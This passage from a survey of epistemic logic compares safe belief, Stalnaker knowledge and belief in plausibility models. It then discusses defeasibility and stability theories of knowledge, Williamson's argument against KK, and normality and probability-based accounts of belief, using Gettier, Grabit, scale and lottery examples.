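Andersen and colleagues also prove that, if all cells are finite, two worlds are bisimilar in their sense exactly when they agree on all formulas of K and conditional belief, and also exactly when they agree on all formulas of K and safe belief. The two languages can still differ in expressive power. The two fireplace models are not bisimilar, and conditional belief can distinguish them with a formula that mentions fireplaces, but a different pair of models may need a different formula. No single formula works for all pairs, as a definition of safe belief in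 terms of K and conditional belief would have to.

Conversely, conditional belief can be defined from K and □ if the agent has the same order at every world in her cell. The longer formula that van Benthem and Smets give then works even when some worlds are incomparable. Demey states that no definition is possible when the order can vary within a cell. This is true, but the two models in Demey's proof do not establish it, because the agent knows p → q in only one of them, and K can express that difference. A simpler pair of models does establish it. Suppose the cell contains three worlds, in which the key is in the kitchen, the hall and the study respectively, and the kitchen world is the actual one. In both models, her order at the hall and study worlds is kitchen ≻ hall ≻ study. At the kitchen world, she has that same order in the first model and kitchen ≻ study ≻ hall in the second. Safe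 belief at the kitchen world depends only on that world, because it is the most plausible in both models, so formulas built from K and □ have the same truth values in both. But her beliefs at the kitchen world conditional on the key not being in the kitchen differ. In the first model she believes that the key is in the hall, and in the second that it is in the study.

### The four attitudes compared

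The table covers K, □ and B in plausibility models, and K_S on Stalnaker's reflexive, transitive and directed frames. The last column concerns factual propositions. If the order is not connected, whether learning a truth can also remove K_S depends on what the agent believes when incomparable worlds become the most plausible. This matters for the defeasibility theory in the next section.

| Attitude | Factive? | Positively introspective? | Negatively introspective? | Logic | What can remove it |
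|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable knowledge (K) | yes | yes | yes | S5 | nothing she could learn |
| Safe belief (□) | yes | yes | no | S4.3 | a false message, but no truth |
| Stalnaker knowledge (K_S) | yes | yes | no | S4.2 | a false message, or a new comparison between worlds |
| Belief (B) | no | yes | yes | KD45 | a false message or a truth |

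## Is knowledge belief that no truth could overturn?

A person who holds a safe belief about the facts would keep it whatever truth they learned. Decades before logicians described safe belief in plausibility models, philosophers had proposed adding a similar condition to the definition of knowledge. Their defeasibility theory also requires the belief to be justified, which safe belief does not.

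### Gettier's problem

*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells one of Gettier's cases from 1963. A man has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The man's belief in his conclusion is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

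He reasoned from a false belief, so one might add that knowledge must not rest on falsehoods. *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (de Almeida and Fett, 2016) shows that this is not enough, using a case adapted from John Turri. A student called Linus tells Dr. Lamb that he owns a Lamborghini. He shows her the title, gives her a ride and parks the car in his garage, and she concludes that he owns it. Linus is lying. The car belonged to a cousin with the same name and birthdate, who had asked him to look after it. But the cousin has since died and left Linus the car in a will that nobody has opened. Lamb reasons from facts about Linus's behaviour to a true conclusion, yet she does not know that he owns the car.

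Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, proposed instead that someone knows φ only if no true proposition would destroy her justification for φ if she added it to her evidence. A true proposition that would destroy it is called a defeater. Lamb has one, since she would no longer be justified in her belief if she learned that Linus was lying. Henry also has one in Alvin Goldman's example, where he looks at a real barn in a town full of papier-mâché imitations that he knows nothing about. He is justified in believing that he sees a barn, but he would not be if he learned about the imitations.

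### Stability without justification

Hans Rott removes justification from the theory in a 2004 paper that appears in *Contextualisms in Epistemology*, edited by Brendel and Jäger (2005). On this version, an agent knows φ if she believes φ and no true information would make her give it up. Rott finds the idea in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that true opinions become knowledge once reasons tie them down. If the agent revises her beliefs as AGM requires, knowledge in this sense is safe belief.

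Treating knowledge as safe belief gives the right result for Lamb. She finds it most plausible that Linus is honest and owns the car. If he is lying, she finds it more plausible that he does not own it than that he has just inherited it. The actual world is therefore less plausible to her than a world where her belief is false, so the belief is not safe. Gettier's own case and the lost-key belief about the window have the same structure.

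But without a justification condition, the account wrongly counts some stubbornly held beliefs as knowledge. Suppose someone is convinced for no good reason that her lottery ticket will win, and ranks every world where it wins above every world where it loses. If the ticket does win, no losing world is at least as plausible as the actual one, so her belief was safe, but she did not know that she would win. The original theory excludes this case because her belief is unjustified. Rott suggests that a belief has some sort of justification if it persists through rational changes. However, the AGM postulates govern how someone revises her beliefs, not how she initially ranks worlds, and the ticket holder can satisfy all of them. Rott himself agrees with David Makinson, who stresses that the AGM model has no structure of justification, rather than with Gärdenfors, who thinks that one can reconstruct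 such a structure.

Rott is more troubled by an agent whose beliefs all happen to be true. The actual world is then among her most plausible worlds, so all her beliefs are safe and she knows everything she believes. Lydia Mechtenberg replies in *The Stability Theory of Knowledge and Belief Revision* (2004) that this result comes from AGM, not from the idea of stability. Under AGM's Preservation postulate, the agent keeps all her old beliefs unless new information contradicts them. Mechtenberg thinks the agent should sometimes give up a belief because a new truth makes it improbable, even if the two are compatible.

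The theory also needs a limit on what an informant may say. Rott distinguishes a critic, who supplies new facts, from a sceptic, who only remarks that something might be false. Suppose the sceptic's remark is true whenever the agent's information leaves the possibility open, and the agent responds by suspending her belief. She could then keep only what she irrevocably knows, because each of her other beliefs is false in some world in her cell. Rott therefore lets only the critic test for knowledge.

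### Truths that mislead

Lehrer and Paxson noticed that a simple ban on defeaters excludes some cases that seem to be knowledge. In their best-known case, you see a man you recognise as Tom Grabit steal a library book. You are right, and you seem to know that Tom stole it. But Tom's mother has said that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was in the library. She is deranged, and there is no twin. If you learned only that she had said this, you would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. She did say it, so the fact that she said it is a defeater by the definition above.

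Safe belief gives the same unwelcome verdict. The ranking has the same structure as Lamb's:

| Plausibility | Lamb's belief that Linus owns the car | Your belief that Tom stole the book |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Linus is honest and owns it | Tom stole it, and his mother said nothing |
| Middle | Linus is lying and does not own it | His mother told the truth, and the twin stole it |
| Lowest (actual) | Linus was lying but has inherited it | His mother's story is false, and Tom stole it |

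In both columns the belief is true at the highest and lowest worlds and false at the middle one. But Lamb seems not to know, while you seem to know, so no definition of knowledge that depends only on the plausibility order and on where the belief is true can be right about both cases.

Defeasibility theorists have two standard answers, both of which use more than a plausibility order. Klein says that a genuine defeater must not work through a falsehood. The mother's statement damages your justification only by supporting the false claim that a twin stole the book. Linus's lie instead directly removes the force of Lamb's evidence, before she draws any false conclusion about who owns the car. To apply this test, we need to know what supports what, and a plausibility order does not contain that information.

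The other answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Barker, John Pollock and Marshall Swain, is that a defeater is genuine only if no further truth defeats it. Once you also learn that the mother is deranged, your justification returns. De Almeida and Fett call such a further truth a restorer and hold that every misleading defeater has one.

If any truth can serve as a restorer, though, every true belief meets the condition. In a plausibility model, the set containing only the actual world is a true proposition, and conditional on it the agent believes every truth. Lamb's belief would therefore survive, because it returns as soon as she learns about the will. Turri has objected that the theory, properly understood, implies that some standard Gettier cases are knowledge. De Almeida and Fett reply that he overlooks a part of Klein's account that most writers have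 neglected.

Philosophers also disagree about whether misleading evidence is always harmless. In Gilbert Harman's example, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated, but she has missed a television broadcast in which the leader's supporters falsely denied it. Harman thinks that she does not know of the assassination, although the denial is as false as the mother's story. Some epistemologists explain this by saying that a misleading truth defeats knowledge if most people in the believer's society are aware of it, and others say it must be one the believer could easily have come across. A plausibility model includes neither condition, since a safe belief must survive every truth, however obscure.

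### One firm mistake

Like misleading testimony, false beliefs can cause trouble. In the island example, the visitor's false belief about something else meant that connecting the order could make her lose her knowledge that the shop was open. A general argument, which Rott credits to Jacob Rosenthal, explains how this happens.

Suppose the visitor correctly believes that the shop is open (s) and falsely believes that the ferry is running (f), and that she is surer of f. A critic tells her, accurately, that f and s are not both true, so she has to give up at least one of them. She gives up s because she holds it less firmly. Her belief in s was not stable, so on the stability theory she never knew that the shop was open.

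The same result holds for beliefs that have nothing to do with ferries or shops. Suppose someone is wrong about the year of a battle, and is at least as sure of that year as she is of what she had for breakfast. On this theory, she does not know what she had for breakfast.

Rott proves that a belief survives revision by every truth exactly when the agent holds it more firmly than every falsehood. In a plausibility model, an agent holds φ more firmly than ψ if the most plausible world where φ fails is less plausible than the most plausible world where ψ fails. The lost key example shows why a belief held more firmly than every falsehood is a safe belief. The falsehood the woman holds most firmly is "the key is not in the study", because it fails only at the actual world, s. She holds a proposition more firmly than that one if it is true at s and at every world at least as plausible as s, which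 is the definition of safe belief. So the less plausible she considers the actual world, the more firmly she must hold a belief for it to count as knowledge.

Losing a true belief does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong. Rott shows that whenever an agent corrects a false belief, she loses some true belief, unless she ends up believing every truth. Suppose she wrongly believed ¬φ and now learns φ, and let ψ be a truth she still does not believe. She used to believe φ → ψ, because it follows from ¬φ. She must now give it up, since otherwise she would infer ψ from φ. For example, the woman who learns that the key is not in the kitchen gives up "if it is not in the kitchen, it is in the study". That belief was true, but she did not know it, because it depended on her mistake about the kitchen, unlike the belief about the shop, which did not depend on the ferry.

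One might therefore let the critic challenge only the basic beliefs on which φ depends, and not an artificial combination such as "f and s". Rott tests this with a variant of the Grabit case. A witness without his glasses sees Grabit steal a book, and his reliable watch shows three o'clock. He is fairly sure that the thief was Grabit and surer of the time. Grabit did steal the book, but at half past three, since the watch had stopped for a while and later reset itself. When the critic truthfully says that Grabit did not steal the book at three, the witness concludes that someone else stole it at three. The restriction still allows this challenge, because "Grabit stole the book at three" was what the witness took himself to observe, and it would be artificial to call it a combination of two more basic beliefs. The stability account therefore implies that he did not know Grabit was the thief,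 although intuitively he did. Rott still thinks that stability captures something important about knowledge, but admits, "I do not know how to repair the stability account."

A theory of knowledge that includes justification can use Klein's test to classify the critic's remark as a misleading defeater, because the remark overturns the belief about Grabit only through the falsehood that someone else stole the book at three. Rott denies that the remark is misleading. The stability theory can't use this reply in any case, because in the stability theory, knowledge depends only on whether the belief survives, not on how the witness loses it.

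Mechtenberg again blames AGM, arguing that a witness who learns that his two beliefs cannot both be true need not drop the weaker one immediately. He can use each in different contexts and wait for information that decides between them. To explain this, Mechtenberg ties belief to action. In Keith DeRose's example, a man who was at his bank on a Saturday two weeks ago is ready to rely on it being open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if an important cheque will bounce should it be closed. Mechtenberg says that in the first context the man believes the bank will be open, and in the second he does not. Believing something in general then means being ready to act on it, despite some risk, in at least one possible context.

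Mechtenberg concludes that under this proposal the problem will very probably arise only in certain contexts and not in general, which is enough to protect the stability theory. But the proposal changes what belief is. The witness now believes that it was Grabit, believes that it was three o'clock, and accepts that these are not both true, so his beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction. The definition also allows someone to believe φ in one context and ¬φ in another, and therefore to believe both in general, which neither AGM nor KD45 permits.

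Mechtenberg also argues that waiting makes the order of the news irrelevant. If the witness had first learned that the time was wrong, he would never have doubted that the thief was Grabit. In plausibility models, the order makes no difference to his final belief even if he doesn't wait. The witness ranks "Grabit at three" first, then "someone else at three", then "Grabit at half past". After the critic's remark he suspects someone else, but when he learns that the time was wrong, he believes again that it was Grabit. This happens whether he deletes worlds or uses either of the two upgrades. Under the stability theory he still lacks knowledge, because even a temporary loss of belief rules it out.

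### Knowledge as the interior of a proposition

Baltag and colleagues report that Stalnaker showed that his notion of knowledge coincides with undefeated belief if the order is connected. But a connected order yields S4.3, and Stalnaker defends the weaker S4.2, so he argued against the defeasibility theory. Baltag and colleagues try to reconcile the two with a topological semantics in which an agent knows a proposition if some true piece of evidence entails it.

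Two operations from topology give the definitions:

- The interior of P is the union of all pieces of evidence that entail P. It contains exactly the worlds where some true piece entails P.
- The closure of P contains exactly the worlds where no true piece of evidence rules P out.

Knowledge of P is the interior of P, and belief in P is the closure of that interior. So she believes P when no true evidence rules out that she knows P. Stalnaker's axioms require an extremally disconnected space, in which the closure of every piece of evidence is also a piece of evidence. The logic of knowledge on these spaces is exactly S4.2. The original island model, where 01 (only the shop is open) and 10 (only the ferry is running) are incomparable, is such a space. Its pieces of evidence are the sets of worlds that, for each world they contain, also contain every world at least as plausible.

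Learning a truth deletes the worlds where it is false and cuts each piece of evidence down to the worlds that remain. Baltag and colleagues prove that, for a factual φ, an agent knows φ if and only if she believes φ after every truthful announcement:

- Suppose she knows φ. Then some true piece of evidence entails φ. Whatever truth she learns, the remainder of that piece still contains the actual world and still entails φ. So she still knows φ and therefore believes it.
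- Suppose she does not know φ, and someone tells her so. This is true, and it deletes every world where she knew φ. Now suppose the remainder of some piece U still entailed φ. The deleted part of U also entailed φ, since she knew φ there, so the whole of U did. But then she knew φ throughout U, and the announcement deleted all of it. So no remaining piece entails φ except the empty one. The interior of φ is empty, its closure is empty too, and she does not believe φ.

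Baltag and colleagues conclude that Stalnaker's objections do not apply in this more general setting, where knowledge is undefeated belief and its logic is S4.2. The theorem is correct, but the island shows what it costs. Suppose the shop is open and there is no ferry, so that 01 is actual, and the visitor learns that f and s are not both true. This deletes 11 and leaves the same order as when the shopkeeper was also the ferry's pilot, so her beliefs depend on how we define belief:

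| Actual world | Belief as the closure of the interior | Belief as truth at all the most plausible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | s and ¬f | exactly one of f and s |
| 10 | f and ¬s | exactly one of f and s |
| 00 | each of f, ¬f, s and ¬s | exactly one of f and s |

With the topological definition, she keeps her belief in s at 01, as the theorem requires, but at 10 she would have kept f instead. She had the same beliefs at both worlds before the announcement and heard the same sentence, so which belief she gives up depends on the facts about the island and not on anything in her mind. At 00 her beliefs are inconsistent, because the remaining order is not directed and the space is therefore no longer extremally disconnected.

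Under the other definition, she suspends judgement about both matters, which seems the reasonable response. But then she loses her belief in s by learning a truth, although she knew s, so knowledge is no longer undefeated belief.

We could instead consider only models that remain extremally disconnected whatever the agent learns. For models based on an order, this requires any two worlds above a common world to be comparable, which is the condition for S4.3. To see why, suppose two incomparable worlds x and y are both above w. If the agent learns that one of these three worlds is actual, no remaining world is above both x and y, so the order is no longer directed. The island order does not satisfy this condition, and once we make 01 and 10 comparable, the argument from unrelated error applies again.

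### When pieces of evidence conflict

Topological evidence models drop the requirement that knowledge survive every truth. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) distinguish hard evidence, which is the agent's information cell, from soft evidence, pieces of which may be false and may contradict one another. The agent combines these pieces by taking intersections and unions. A justification for φ is a resulting piece that entails φ and is compatible with every other piece she has. She believes φ if she has a justification for it, and knows φ if she has a true one. Belief is equivalent to the possibility of knowledge, as in Stalnaker's system.

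These models count only the evidence an agent has, which Bjorndahl and Özgün call evidence in hand, whereas the defeasibility theory also counts evidence she has never come across. In these models, you know that Tom Grabit stole the book as long as you have not heard his mother's story. If you hear it and count it as evidence, it contradicts what you saw, and you lose your justification. For the same reason, Henry knows that he is looking at a barn, though many philosophers deny this. Whether Lamb knows depends on how we describe her evidence. She knows if it is the set of worlds where Linus owns the car, because that evidence is true. If the set includes only worlds where he is also honest about owning it, the evidence is false and does not give her knowledge.

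Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes illustrate how knowledge can disappear with a murder trial. Charles killed his wife and intended to, and in the example either the act or the intent is enough to make him guilty. Alice, the jury foreperson, and Bob, the detective, have different evidence:

| | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | A colleague's testimony shows that Charles intended to kill her | A friend's alibi puts him elsewhere at the time |
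| Bob | A drunk witness saw him do it | Love letters, which Charles forged, suggest that he had no intent |

Alice's evidence of intent entails that Charles is guilty. It is compatible with the alibi, since he could have intended the murder without committing it, so she knows he is guilty. Bob knows it too, because the witness's statement is compatible with the letters. But if they pool their evidence, the alibi and the letters together entail that Charles is innocent. Every piece of evidence for his guilt now conflicts with some other piece, so neither Alice nor Bob even believes he is guilty.

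A single true piece of evidence can have the same effect. Suppose Alice learns that Charles either killed his wife and intended to, or did neither. Combined with the false alibi, this gives her evidence that he did neither, which contradicts her evidence of intent. She loses her knowledge of his guilt because she was mistaken about the act, much as the visitor lost her belief about the shop because she was mistaken about the ferry. On the evidence model, Alice did know that Charles was guilty before she learned this, whereas the stability theory would imply that she never did.

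Logicians usually assume that a group knows at least as much as each of its members. Alice and Bob violate this assumption if group knowledge is what the members would know after pooling their evidence, and some authors object to that definition for this reason. Saúl Fernández instead defines group knowledge by combining what the members know, so that Alice and Bob together know that Charles is guilty. To reach that result by talking to each other, they would have to share only the evidence that gives them knowledge. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes reply that Alice and Bob cannot select this evidence, because neither can tell which of their beliefs are knowledge. Alice and Bob can only share everything they have, including the alibi and the forged letters.

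## What happens when plausibility comes from normality or probability?

Safe belief obeys KK because a plausibility order is transitive. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that KK fails for knowledge based on inexact observation, such as a glance at a distant object or a reading from a cheap instrument. Philosophers have built models of such knowledge in which one world counts against another only if it is sufficiently more normal. They have also tried to derive normality from probability, which changes how beliefs respond to new information.

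### Williamson's argument against KK

Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree. He can see that it is not 0 inches tall, but he can't judge its height to the inch. If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall, because he would have judged a tree of i inches in the same way and been wrong. This is a margin-for-error principle. Magoo has thought about his eyesight, so he knows that the principle holds for every number i. Now suppose that his knowledge also obeys KK and closure:

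1. He knows that the tree is not i inches tall, by assumption.
2. He knows that he knows this, by KK.
3. He knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall, by reflecting on his eyesight.
4. He therefore knows that it is not i + 1 inches tall, by closure.

Starting from 0 inches and repeating these steps, he eventually "knows" that the tree is not its actual height, which contradicts factivity. Williamson keeps the margin for error and rejects KK.

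Several replies are about the margin for error. Williamson supports it with close cases where the height is slightly different. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that this support is missing when the quantity has the same value in every close case. For example, if an object could not easily have had a different length, there is no close case where the same judgement about its length is false. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, distinguish what Magoo can tell by looking from what he works out by reflection. The margin applies to his eyesight, but step 4 gives him knowledge by reflection, and repeating the argument from step 1 requires the margin to apply to that knowledge too. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, defend models in which justified true belief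 can fall short of knowledge but KK still holds.

Williamson has also argued for a stronger conclusion, that someone can know something even though it is extremely improbable on her evidence that she knows it. Suppose she glances at a clock with one hand and no markings, and wherever the hand is, her knowledge leaves open exactly the 2h + 1 positions within h steps of it. She then knows that the hand is in this range. If the hand were at any other position in the range, she would not know this, because she would leave open some position outside the range. If her evidence is what she knows, and all the open positions are equally probable, the probability that she has this knowledge is 1/(2h + 1). Dividing the clock face into finer steps makes this probability as small as one likes.

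### Normality with a threshold

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, present a framework that can express both sides of this dispute. In their main example, Bjorn steps on an inexpensive scale that reads 175.4 pounds. He learns only roughly how much he weighs. His evidence is the reading, so all the worlds with that reading form one information cell, whatever he weighs in them. The larger the scale's error in a world, the less normal the world is.

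The framework uses two relations. The first, v ≽ w, now means that v is at least as normal as w, and it is reflexive and transitive. The second, v ≫ w, means that v is sufficiently more normal than w. No world is sufficiently more normal than itself, and v ≫ w implies v ≽ w. If u ≽ v, v ≫ w and w ≽ x, then u ≫ x. Goodman and Salow allow readers to replace "normal" with "plausible" throughout.

Belief and knowledge then have these clauses:

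Bjorn believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world v in w's cell for which no world in that cell is sufficiently more normal than v.

Bjorn knows φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world v in w's cell such that w is not sufficiently more normal than v.

So his beliefs rule out worlds that are much less normal than some other open world, while his knowledge rules out only worlds that are much less normal than the actual one. Irrevocable knowledge, K, still requires truth in every world in the cell, so he has no irrevocable knowledge about his weight.

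For simplicity, suppose that the scale's error is a whole number of pounds, that only its size matters, and that one world is sufficiently less normal than another when its error is at least 2 pounds larger. Every world with an error of 2 or more is then sufficiently less normal than the world with no error, so Bjorn believes that the error is at most 1. If the error is actually 1, only worlds with an error of 3 or more are sufficiently less normal than the actual world, so he knows that the error is at most 2.

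However, he does not know that he knows this. For all he knows, the error is 2, and if it were, he would know only that it is at most 3. Each further level of knowledge raises the bound by one pound, so he does know that he knows that the error is at most 3.

Bjorn also believes that the error is at most 1 without believing that he knows this, which violates the full belief axiom. His beliefs leave open errors of 0 and 1, and he would know that the error is at most 1 if it were 0, but not if it were 1. Stalnaker's definition of belief still holds, though, so Bjorn believes φ if and only if, for all he knows, he knows φ. This is because an error of 0 is always compatible with what he knows, and with that error he would know all and only what he believes.

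Both failures have the same cause. The relation "not sufficiently less normal than" is not transitive. An error of 2 is not sufficiently less normal than one of 1, and an error of 3 is not sufficiently less normal than one of 2, but an error of 3 is sufficiently less normal than one of 1. So ≫ is not a strict weak order, which would require this relation to be transitive.

If ≫ is a strict weak order, both principles return:

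- For KK, suppose that v is open at w and u is open at v, so neither w ≫ v nor v ≫ u holds. If w ≫ u held, one of these would have to hold too. So u is open at w, and whatever is true at all the worlds open at w is true at all the worlds open at v.
- For full belief, suppose that no world is sufficiently more normal than v, and that u is open at v. If t ≫ u held for some t, then t ≫ v or v ≫ u would hold, and neither does. So u is also a world that his beliefs leave open, and at v he knows everything he believes.

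Whenever all the worlds in a cell are comparable and every difference in normality counts as a sufficient difference, knowledge is truth at all the worlds at least as normal as the actual one, which is safe belief. Goodman and Salow therefore treat Baltag and Smets's plausibility models as a special case of their framework.

They reject the assumption that every difference in normality is sufficient for knowledge, because it fits the scale badly. Even a perfect reading does not tell Bjorn his exact weight, so under this assumption several weights would have to share the top level of normality. An increase in the scale's error would then affect how normal a world is only if it were large enough. It is simpler to hold that every increase matters, but that small differences must add up before Bjorn gains knowledge.

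### Keeping KK without giving up the threshold

A different clause for knowledge restores KK while leaving ≫ as it is. Goodman and Salow consider a clause on which v is open at w if no world is sufficiently more normal than v, or if v ≽ w. In *Knowledge from Probability* they call this kind of clause Stalnakerian and the previous one Williamsonian. With the scale, the two clauses give these results:

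| Actual error | Believes it is at most | Knows it is at most (Williamsonian) | Knows it is at most (Stalnakerian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

KK holds on the Stalnakerian clause because no new worlds become open when we move from w to a world open at w. If v ≽ w, any world at least as normal as v is also at least as normal as w. And if no world is sufficiently more normal than v, the same is true of every world at least as normal as v.

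The last two rows show the drawback. When the error is 2, Bjorn knows that it is at most 2, so he rules out every error larger than the actual one. Williamson calls this cliff-edge knowledge and thinks it is impossible when observation is inexact, because knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false. Goodman and Salow leave the question open, but point out that one need not share Williamson's reason for rejecting such knowledge. The Williamsonian clause also excludes it, and is simple enough to be attractive in its own right.

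The clauses also give different results for someone whose beliefs all happen to be true. When the error is 1, everything Bjorn believes about the scale is true. On the Stalnakerian clause, he knows all of it, as he would if knowledge were safe belief. This is the result that troubled Rott. On the Williamsonian clause, he does not know that the error is at most 1, although he truly believes it.

Both clauses deny knowledge in a standard kind of Gettier case. Suppose the error is 4. Bjorn believes that it is at most 1, so he also believes that it is either at most 1 or exactly 4. That second belief is true and justified, so he would know it if knowledge were simply justified true belief. But errors of 2 and 3 are more normal than the actual one, so both clauses leave them open, and he does not know the disjunction.

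The Williamsonian clause has trouble with incomparable worlds. Suppose Bjorn also takes his temperature, and the thermometer's errors are not comparable in normality with the scale's. The thermometer is accurate and the scale is slightly off. A world where the scale is perfect and the thermometer is wildly wrong is not less normal than the actual one, so the clause does not exclude it. A tiny error in the scale would therefore leave Bjorn knowing nothing about his temperature. The Stalnakerian clause excludes that world, because it is not at least as normal as the actual one and a world where both instruments are accurate is sufficiently more normal than it. Bjorn then keeps his knowledge of his temperature despite the scale's error, as the visitor to the island kept her knowledge about one matter despite an error about another before her two possible mistakes were ranked.

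### Orders that vary from world to world

Introspection can also fail if the order depends on which world is actual. Suppose the woman who lost her key has ruled out the bedroom, so her cell contains only the kitchen, the hall and the study. If the key is in the study, her order is kitchen ≻ study ≻ hall. If it is in the kitchen, her order is hall ≻ kitchen ≻ study. The kitchen and the study have windows, and the hall does not.

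In the study world, she safely believes that the key is in a room with a window. She does not safely believe that she safely believes it, because in the kitchen world she ranks the hall first. She is also wrong about what she believes. In the study world she believes that the key is in the kitchen, but in the kitchen world she believes that it is in the hall. So in the study world she believes that she believes it is in the hall. But with a threshold, Bjorn's beliefs are the same throughout his cell, so he always knows what he believes.

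One reason to let the order vary between worlds is that people can be wrong about their evidence. If Bjorn misreads the scale, his evidence leaves open some worlds where he would have different evidence, so information cells no longer divide the worlds into separate groups. *Knowledge from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2021) handles such cases by giving each world its own pair of normality relations, based on the agent's evidence there.

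Others have argued that the relations must vary from world to world because what is normal is contingent. It may be normal for Anna to be awake after midnight if she usually stays up late, but not otherwise. Goodman and Salow reply that a world already includes Anna's habits, so a world where she usually stays up late and does so tonight can be more normal than one where she has the same habit but goes to bed early, whichever world is actual.

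### Why high probability is not enough for belief

The threshold suggests a link with probability, since small differences in evidence can also add up until a belief is justified. On the simplest proposal, often called the Lockean view, a rational agent believes whatever is sufficiently probable given her evidence. Suppose the probability threshold is 0.99 and she considers a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will. She believes the same of every other ticket, and also believes that some ticket will win. These beliefs cannot all be true, so if her beliefs were closed under conjunction, she would believe a contradiction.

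Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a larger lottery recreates it. Even a threshold of 1 fails when there are infinitely many possibilities. If Bjorn's weight can be any real number in some range, each exact weight has probability 0, so he would be certain, for each weight, that it is not his.

Friedman and Halpern's framework shows which feature of probability causes the trouble. They use plausibility measures, which assign a value to each set of worlds. The values need not be numbers, and some may be incomparable, but a set is never less plausible than any of its subsets. An agent believes φ if φ is more plausible than ¬φ. Her beliefs are closed under conjunction if the measure meets this condition for any sets X, Y and Z that have no worlds in common:

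If X ∪ Y is more plausible than Z, and X ∪ Z is more plausible than Y, then X is more plausible than Y ∪ Z.

Probability violates the condition in a lottery with three tickets. Any two tickets together are more likely to win than the third, but no single ticket is more likely to win than the other two together. A plausibility order meets the condition if it ranks sets by their most plausible worlds.

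Baltag and Smets connect probability with plausibility models by interpreting belief as probability 1. They take conditional probabilities as basic, so that φ can have a probability given ψ even if ψ has probability 0. In finite models, these conditional probabilities determine the plausibility order, with v ≽ w when v has a probability above 0 given that v or w is actual. A conditional belief has conditional probability 1, and a safe belief has probability 1 given every true proposition.

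This also allows for degrees of safety. The degree to which φ is safe is its lowest probability conditional on any true proposition. Suppose someone holds ticket 5 in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and ticket 8 will win. The probability that her ticket will lose is 0.999, but it is only 1/2 conditional on the true proposition that ticket 5 or ticket 8 will win. In this model she does not believe that her ticket will lose, because all the tickets are tied in the plausibility order. Her beliefs are consistent, but she believes only what is certain.

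### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb allows beliefs with a probability below 1, but requires their probability to stay high under new information. In the basic version, φ is stable if its probability is above 1/2 given every proposition compatible with φ. Stability is a probabilistic counterpart of strong belief, not of safe belief. The agent believes whatever follows from some stable proposition she accepts, so her beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction.

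If there are finitely many worlds and each has a positive probability, a proposition that is false somewhere is stable if and only if its least probable world is more probable than all the worlds where it is false put together. Suppose the probabilities that the key is in the kitchen, the hall and the study are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "In the kitchen or the hall" is stable, because 0.3 is greater than 0.2. "In the kitchen" is not, because 0.5 is not greater than 0.3 + 0.2. In the fair lottery no ticket is more probable than another, so the only stable proposition is the trivial one, and nobody believes that a given ticket will lose. A ticket holder can still believe that her own ticket will lose if she divides the possibilities into just two, "it wins" and "it loses". Her beliefs therefore depend on which question she is considering.

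*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* examines agents who always believe the strongest stable proposition and update their probabilities on what they learn. These agents do not satisfy the AGM postulates, as the lost key example shows. The woman believes that the key is in the kitchen or the hall. If she learns that it is, the probability that it is in the kitchen rises to 0.625, and "in the kitchen" becomes stable. She gains a belief by learning something she already believed, which violates AGM. Leitgeb's own theory does satisfy AGM. Goodman and Salow show in *Belief revision normalized* that it does so, in effect, by letting the probability threshold vary with the agent's evidence.

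They object that stability leaves people with too few beliefs. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability of needing exactly m flips and the probability of needing more than m flips are both (1/2)^m. "At most m flips" is therefore never stable, however large m is, and on Leitgeb's theory nobody should believe that the coin will land heads within a million flips.

### Deriving normality from probability

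Goodman and Salow keep the requirement that beliefs be probable, but apply it to whole sets of worlds. Their construction has four steps:

1. The context supplies a question, which divides the worlds into groups according to its answers.
2. A world is at least as normal as another if its answer is at least as probable, given the agent's evidence.
3. World w is sufficiently more normal than v if, given that things are no more normal than in w, the probability that they are more normal than in v reaches a threshold t.
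4. Belief and knowledge then follow from the clauses for normality.

The agent ranks the answers by probability and keeps them, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches t. She also keeps any that tie with the last one. She believes whatever is true in every remaining world. Her beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, and each has a probability of at least t.

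With t = 0.99, she believes the coin will land heads within seven flips, since the probability of heads is about 0.992 within seven flips and 0.984 within six. More generally, needing j flips is sufficiently less normal than needing i flips when j exceeds i by at least 7. This has the same structure as Bjorn's scale, but with a threshold of 7 instead of 2, so KK again fails on the Williamsonian clause. For a quantity such as weight, where every exact value has probability 0, Goodman and Salow rank the values by probability density, the height of the probability curve. If the errors follow a bell curve and t is about 0.954, the agent believes the true value lies within two standard deviations of the reading.

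The construction needs a question because comparing very detailed worlds one by one gives absurd results. Suppose a computer will almost certainly turn on and display a random ten-digit number. The chance that it stays off is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of any particular number is less than 1 in a billion. If each number counted as a separate answer, staying off would be the most normal outcome, and the agent would not believe that the computer will turn on. The question "will it turn on?" avoids this by grouping all the numbers into one answer.

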